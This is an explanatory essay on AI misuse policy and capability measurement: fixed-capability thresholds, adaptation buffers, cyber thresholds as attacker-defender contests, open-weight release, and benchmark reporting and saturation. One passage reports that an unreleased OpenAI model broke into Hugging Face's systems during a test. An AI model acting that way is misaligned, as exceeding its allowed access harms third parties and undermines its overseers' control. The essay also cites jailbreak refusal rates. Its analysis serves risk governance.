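In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. With a "frontier target", policymakers care about the most advanced systems at any given time, perhaps because they want to know how fast AI is progressing. With a "fixed-capability target", they care about one level of ability, such as enough to help a novice make a known pathogen. The most advanced models reach that level first, and cheaper ones reach it later.

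Toner is writing about policy and doesn't use the idea of a sufficiency-based task. If we apply that idea here, the novice's value curve looks like a step, because once a model gives enough help, a stronger one adds little except a better chance of success. A stronger model might help design something worse than any known weapon, but that is a different task, and Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate threshold for it.

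For this kind of harm, a model's rank is irrelevant. A small, cheap model that reaches the level two years after the first frontier model gives each user much the same help. The total risk could be higher, because more people can run the cheap model and there may be nobody who can block their requests.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper models catch up. A developer invests i dollars in training a model. The money buys an amount of computation, f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. The computation then produces a model with performance p, which depends on how efficient the algorithms are:

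p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve over time, reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect).

One of their examples is an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of almost fourfold a year. Suppose a dangerous capability would cost $200 million to train today and this cost falls fourfold a year. Developers with constant budgets would reach it at very different times:

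| Budget for one training run | Time until it buys the capability |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 6 months |
| $5 million | 2 years 8 months |
| $20,000 | 6 years 8 months |

By the time the smallest developer reached that level, the largest developer's $100 million would buy as much performance as $1 trillion does today. The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and others get them later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest developers closely and use the delay to prepare.

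The real timetable could be quite different, partly for reasons that Pilz and colleagues discuss. Budgets aren't constant, and the largest have grown fastest. The leading laboratories also now publish less about their methods, which slows everyone else down. But the developer with $20,000 could skip training and use a model whose weights another company has published or somebody has stolen. Since open-weight models trail the leading models by months, the delay could be much shorter than falling training costs alone would suggest.

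The rule that large developers come first has exceptions too. Some specialised biological models need very little computation, so a dangerous capability could first appear in one of them. And a large developer that doesn't test thoroughly may release a dangerous model before discovering what it can do.

### Time to adapt

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner's examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also urged more work on adaptation to complement changing what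 models can do.

Toner was answering people who want to indefinitely stop dangerous models from spreading. Nuclear controls work partly because weapons need enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also points out. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner expects controls on AI to become more invasive and less effective in the same way, because a laptop with a good gaming chip can often do what took a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier.

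The most serious objection is that the buffer may be too short. A few months might be enough to fix a particular flaw in widely used software, but not to build vaccine factories or replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals. Toner accepts this, and adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Toner also thinks our chances would be poor if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together.

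Short buffers are a reason to start adapting before a model crosses a threshold, which requires good forecasts. They are also a reason to delay the spread of dangerous models. Toner supports limited delays, so the essay's title overstates the disagreement with advocates of restriction. Pilz and colleagues go further. They think governments may have to restrict the spread of a capability from the start if it strongly favours attackers.

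### Harms that depend on a contest

Toner puts hacking critical infrastructure in the same class as biological weapons. This makes sense for today's power grid, since breaking into it takes a certain level of skill, and any model that reaches that level is dangerous. But the grid's operators can also use better models to find and fix its flaws. Over a few years, the skill an attacker needs therefore depends on how much the defences have improved, much as the worth of an argument in court depends on the opponent's.

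A fixed threshold can then be wrong in both directions. Suppose a laboratory requires stronger safeguards when a model's hacking ability reaches 6 on some scale that also measures defence:

| | Attackers' ability | Defenders' ability | Threshold crossed? | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5 | 3 | No | Attackers |
| Year 3 | 8 | 12 | Yes | Defenders |

In the first year, the threshold misses a real danger. In the third, it triggers strict safeguards on a model that defenders could probably handle, and those safeguards might block some of the defenders' own work.

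This example goes beyond the sources. Pilz and colleagues discuss zero-sum competition in trading, law and entertainment, and treat attack and defence separately. They do argue that large developers could use their lead to protect others from weaker models. If performance reached a ceiling, that lead would shrink, and the danger would depend on whether the capability naturally favours attack or defence. Even then, a large developer could run many more copies of its model than a small group of attackers.

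OpenAI's wording comes closest to treating cyberattacks as a contest. OpenAI explains its High threshold by saying that automated attacks might upset the current balance between offence and defence, and its Critical threshold refers to "hardened" targets. That threshold rises as defences improve if testers interpret "hardened" by the standards of the day, but not if they keep using the same old test systems.

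There are good reasons, however, not to treat cybersecurity purely as a contest. A stronger model protects nobody until somebody uses it to fix systems, and Toner counts AI-based defence as only one part of adaptation. A hospital that never updates its software stays at the same level of defence, so any model able to break into it remains dangerous. The gap between attackers and the weakest targets that people depend on matters most, and it can grow even while the best-defended companies pull ahead of attackers. Cybersecurity thresholds probably need both a fixed part, for systems that rarely change, and a part that laboratories review often.

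Attackers may also have the advantage even when defenders have better models. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

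A capability test can quickly stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, so that benchmark could no longer measure progress, and OpenAI was also concerned that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had the model try to break into a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new ways into both.

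OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, delayed its largest run for longer, and continued smaller work under stricter controls. It then concluded that the new safeguards were good enough for release. One of these is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get around the restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts for abuse.

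A threshold that applies only at release can come too late. During a test in July, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

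### Restricting access or removing the capability

In November 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

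This arrangement works well when attackers and defenders compete, because defenders get the full capability while attackers get a restricted version. It does less to prevent harms that require only a fixed level of help. Fable's safeguards can keep novices from getting that help from Fable, but not from an equally capable open-weight model released a few months later.

Moonshot couldn't use the same approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't take it back. Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

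The removal therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. It also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that may matter little to someone who can retry. If attempts were independent, a model with an 81% success rate would succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because models often fail the same task repeatedly. Whether the removal made anyone safer depends on where the dangerous level lies, which we can't tell from the score alone. If an attacker needs a model that scores 85%, Moonshot kept Kimi below that level, but if 50% is enough, both versions are well above it. Somebody could also try to train the missing material back into the published model.

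### When another model has already crossed the threshold

Once a dangerous model is widely available, a company can argue that releasing another one makes little difference. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis, and its policy allows it under certain conditions. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

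The distinction between fixed-level harms and contests affects how convincing the argument is. Suppose an open-weight model without safeguards already gives novices all the help they need to make a known weapon. A second model that gives the same help adds little risk, though it could still reach people who wouldn't have used the first. In a contest, a model that is better at attacking than anything available can add a lot of risk, even if hundreds of weaker hacking models are public.

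The argument also assumes that the other models will stay available. If five companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can cite the other four to justify its own release, although all five could reduce the risk by holding back together.

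## How should capability be reported for each kind of task?

When a task is either done or not done, the failure rate is more informative than the success rate. Suppose a new model updates 99.9% of customer records correctly, up from 99.0%. The success rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong records per 10,000 falls from 100 to 10. A rise from 50.0% to 50.9% would also prevent 90 errors, but 4,910 would remain. With only ten left, a firm using the model might stop reviewing every update. An agent that has to get twenty such steps right would succeed 98% of the time instead of 82%.

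On an open-ended task, a pass rate doesn't measure how good the passing outputs are. If the share of sales pages that a company could publish rises from 60% to 70%, fewer drafts need rewriting, but the increase doesn't show whether the publishable pages sell any better. Two models could both pass 70% of the time even if one wrote pages that sold twice as much.

A single percentage also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six research-level mathematics problems, or 13% of the set, in each of two runs, but only four of the six were the same. An average over several subjects can similarly hide a weakness in one of them. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index but three points behind it on software. A firm that wants a coding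 agent could easily pick the weaker one if it relied on the general index.

### A report on a task that can be finished

A useful report first states the completion criterion and how it was checked, because a result can pass the check without meeting the criterion. It then gives the number of failures, the number of cases and a confidence interval.

*Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) compared two models on 47 jobs in office programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Claude Fable 5 completed all 47, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed 45. Fable's perfect score rules out failure rates above about 6.2% at 95% confidence, and GLM's two failures are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14.5%. A firm that can accept a 1% failure rate can't tell from these results whether either model is good enough.

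Reports should list failures by kind, since some do much more harm than others. It also helps to know whether different models make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* looked at tasks that two models from different laboratories both failed. The models shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. A firm that uses one model to check another's work will therefore miss more errors than it would expect from their separate failure rates.

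The last item to report is cost, which Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes per task beside its scores. On its main index in September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, even though Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of OpenAI's previous model. To get the cost per completed task, a buyer still has to allow for failed attempts.

A short report on the address changes could look like this (all the figures are invented):

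| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Change a customer's address as an email requests |
| Completion criterion | The right field of the right record contains the new address, and nothing else has changed |
| Cases | 2,000 requests, drawn at random from the past year |
| Check | Two clerks separately compare each email with the record, and a third settles disagreements |
| Failures | 12, or 0.6% (95% confidence interval: 0.3% to 1.0%) |
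| Wrong address in the right record | 9 failures, costing about $60 each |
| Wrong customer's record changed | 3 failures, costing about $600 each |
| Repeat attempts | 10 of the 12 requests failed again three times out of three |
| Clerks on the same requests | 20 failures, or 1.0% |
| Cost per correct update | 5 cents for the model, or $1.23 including the cost of errors |

Reporting only that the model is 99.4% accurate would be correct but would leave out the most useful facts. The three changes to the wrong customer's record account for 77% of the cost of errors. Three failures are too few for a good estimate of how often this happens, so the firm should next test many more requests from customers who share a name. Running the model twice on each request would hardly help, because it nearly always fails on the same ones.

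### A report on a task that can always be done better

A report on open-ended work has to name what it compared the model's work with. "Better than a human" could refer to a beginner with ten minutes or an expert with a week. The choice of tasks matters too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design and trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but the scores are weak evidence about ordinary office work.

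A report of win rates should show ties separately. Win rates don't measure how much better the winning work was, so the report should also include a continuous measure if one exists, such as sales or a program's running time. It should give the spread too, because a model with a good average may sometimes produce something terrible.

The result may also depend heavily on how much computing the model used. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, argues that asking a model again adds little once it has told you what experts already know, but that using billions of tokens on one problem can be worthwhile if the solution is new and widely useful. For work that seeks new solutions, the report should give scores at several levels of computing.

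First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, published two points on such a curve in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for a total of $1,888. The two extra solutions cost an average of $926 each, which might be worth paying only for a mathematician who needs one of them.

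The thirty expert reviewers also judged explanations and citations separately from correctness. Four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses got negative average scores for their explanations. These ratings matter to a journal editor, but not to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true.

Here is an invented report on sales pages:

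| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Write a sales page from a product description |
| Minimum | Correct price and no false claims; 194 of 200 drafts met it |
| Comparison | Pages by copywriters with at least five years' experience, who had four hours each |
| Judges | Three shoppers per pair, who didn't know which page was the model's |
| Outcome | 104 wins, 30 ties and 66 losses, counting any draft below the minimum as a loss |
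| Win rate, with each tie as half a win | 59.5% (95% confidence interval: 53% to 66%) |
| Median rating out of 100 | 72 for the model, 69 for the copywriters |
| Range without the best and worst tenths | 45 to 88 for the model, 58 to 80 for the copywriters |
| Win rate at different budgets | 52% at $1 a page, 59.5% at $10, 63% at $100 |

The model wins more often, but its worst pages are much worse than the copywriters' worst. A company that publishes the first draft without reading it might prefer the copywriter. One that can generate five drafts and pick the best would benefit from the model's wider range. The gain from spending $100 instead of $10 is small enough that it could be due to chance. Sales would be a better measure than ratings, but a live test needs many visitors.

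### When a test runs out

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its original 50 problems. Each problem is based on weeks of research and has an answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

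Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test for AI models, saturated after 14 months. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier model. AI models have now solved every problem at least once between them, but Astra, at 97.6%, didn't solve them all in one run.

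Mistakes in the questions can also limit scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven after OpenAI found more errors than expected. MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, still has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a model can't honestly score much above 93% on MMLU. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them could be noise.

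METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it becomes less precise as models solve the longest tasks. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

In a podcast about benchmarks, staff at Epoch AI argue that even a test that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. For tasks that can be finished, a saturated test can also be used to check whether cheaper models are good enough, as long as the test has enough cases to measure the reliability the job requires.

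### What comes after a saturated test

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the old tests had four things in common: they used only text, they were easy to grade, their tasks took a few hours at most, and human experts did better than AI on them. Test designers can make a harder test by giving up at least one of these features.

One option is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of such problems whose solutions a program can check. At the collection's launch in July 2026, Epoch gave each model four attempts per problem and a budget of a million output tokens per attempt. Epoch publishes no percentage scores, because it retires each problem once someone solves it, and it estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution a program could confirm.

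In August, a team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two of the 668 rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding such a grid is hard, but a computer can check one in moments. Deciding who deserves the credit is harder than checking the grid. According to the log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch used to label each solution as either human or AI. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", because several teams had directed AI so closely that neither label fitted.

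Most open problems call for a proof, which a simple program can't check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ask for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. They chose 68 open conjectures linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five models one attempt at each, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. If Astra used the full $300 on every attempt, each solution cost roughly $10,000.

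Astra solved five of the 68 with larger budgets and repeated attempts, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom report these extra results separately from the benchmark score. They found that their software had calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, which gave it almost twice the intended budget. They corrected the costs and removed a solution that had actually cost $405. Both "2 of 68" and "5 of 68" are accurate, but without those details the second would make the model look much stronger.

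These proofs are extremely hard, but each is either valid or not, so the tests don't measure open-ended quality. Tests that score the best result a model can find come closer. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training, and AlgoTune measures how much it can speed up numerical programs. The best score on PostTrainBench was 51.1% in May 2026. Such tests can still measure progress after models overtake people, but Cunningham warns that their scores are harder to interpret because the record keeps changing. A report should therefore state the date and size of the record that the model beat.

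Another option is to make finishable tasks much longer. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild a program from its instructions and a working copy, without seeing the original code. The results must match exactly, and the designers can choose a bigger program to make the task harder. Before the release, models could rebuild a program with about 16,000 lines of code, a task that one of the designers guessed would take an engineer weeks. They made progress on programs of around 100,000 lines but hadn't finished them within a billion tokens.

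Designers can also give up easy grading and test models in real settings. CRUX, a group of researchers, runs trials in which nobody can specify success neatly or grade it automatically. An older example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose official judges graded AI solutions by the same standards as the students'. Epoch AI suggests having law reviews and short-story contests judge AI work in the same way. Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, as described earlier, and gave six models 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Trials like these are closer to the work that firms care about, but they are slow, and people have to grade every new model.

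### Why progress can look sudden

A pass mark can turn steady progress into a jump. Suppose a model has to do ten sums and gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each sum right with probability p, it passes with probability p¹⁰. Sales pages behave in a similar way if they have to reach a quality of 7. The table assumes that both skills improve by the same amount with each release, and that the quality of pages varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1:

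| Release | One sum right | All ten right | Average page quality | Pages that reach 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | 2% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 6 | 16% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% | 7 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% | 8 | 84% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% | 9 | 98% |

Someone who saw only the third column might think the model suddenly learned arithmetic around the fourth release. Progress seems to slow at the end of the last column, although the fifth release improved the pages as much as the others did.

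When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), many researchers believed that large models abruptly gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. They showed that some of these jumps disappeared when they changed the scoring. In arithmetic, for example, scores rose smoothly once nearly correct answers earned partial credit.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) separates the number of parts in a task from the skill that each part requires. In its example, ten simple additions that must all be correct to pass are much harder to pass than one, but the reasoning is no more difficult. A low score on the ten reflects accumulated errors and underestimates the model's arithmetic.

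Which score to report depends on how it will be used. For a payroll clerk who needs all ten sums to be right, a jump in the pass rate is a real improvement, because nine correct sums may be as useless as none. The score for a single sum is much more helpful for forecasting what the next model will do, because it gives early warning that the pass rate is about to rise. A laboratory watching for a dangerous ability should track both scores.

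### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

If DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on a mathematics test, we still can't predict whether it will solve a particular problem, even if we know that the problem is very easy. Zhou and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, tried to fix this by rating problems and models on the same 18 scales. Their method, ADeLe, works as follows:

1. A language model rates how much each problem demands of 18 kinds, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description of each level.
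2. The researchers test a model on thousands of rated problems and plot its success rate against each demand.
3. The model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
4. A second program uses the ratings to predict whether the model will solve a new problem.

With four scales instead of 18, a model might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2. It would probably fail a problem with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low. An average score could not have predicted the failure or the reason for it.

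Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 problems and tested 15 models. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, their method correctly predicted success or failure about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o, including on unfamiliar tasks. It also helps explain why the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another that demands much more.

Predicting a model's success with 88% accuracy is less impressive if the model nearly always succeeds. If a model gets 80% of problems right, predicting success every time would be correct 80% of the time. The comparison with other prediction methods is therefore better evidence, and ADeLe predicted better than they did, especially on new kinds of task.

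For the address changes, the method's main weakness is that it defines ability by a 50% success rate. An ability of 3 means the model fails half of the problems at that level, but the firm needs to know the level at which it fails fewer than one in a hundred. For the sales page, the weakness is more basic, because the method predicts success or failure, and an open-ended task has neither until someone sets a passing standard. A company could use it to estimate the chance that a page will beat an average copywriter's, but not how much better the page will be. Zhou and colleagues leave subjective and interactive tests for later work. In their supplement to the *Nature* study, they also warn that many charts of a model's "capabilities" only show average scores by subject, which depend on how hard the questions were.

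### What the laboratories publish

Laboratories report their results in launch announcements and in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, highlights scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Scores this close to the maximum show that the tests are too easy for Astra, but not how far ahead it is of other models that also score near the maximum.

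The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the software around the model. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Astra got that score with the standard software the benchmark provides for every company's models, and came close to 100% only with a custom adapter. The higher score is relevant to a customer who can use the same adapter, and the lower one is fairer for comparing models. A good report would give both side by side. Anthropic did so in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage that Cunningham quotes. On one task, the model made a piece of code 427 times faster with experimental software and 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard software. But both figures are the model's best results, so they don't show what a typical attempt would produce.

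Laboratories also choose which tests to report. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gave a score on only one benchmark that tests whether a model can keep track of a very long text. Claude Mythos scored 80%, compared with less than 40% for earlier models. A single benchmark can't show whether this large improvement extends to other long texts.

A laboratory may also have seen the test. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI was using when it tested GPT-5 Pro. Epoch withheld the other 20, which included five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved. Epoch published the results for the two groups separately, so readers could see that access to the problems hadn't obviously raised the score.

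Announcements of discoveries should also report failed attempts and what went into each success. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also wanted to know the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of each solution was already in the literature.

OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026 met some of these standards. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its model had solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. But only 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which lowers the success rate to about 6%. Many of the others covered special cases. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so readers can't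 judge how much guidance the model received on the rest.

Outside reviewers have found similar gaps in the tests themselves. In October, Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.
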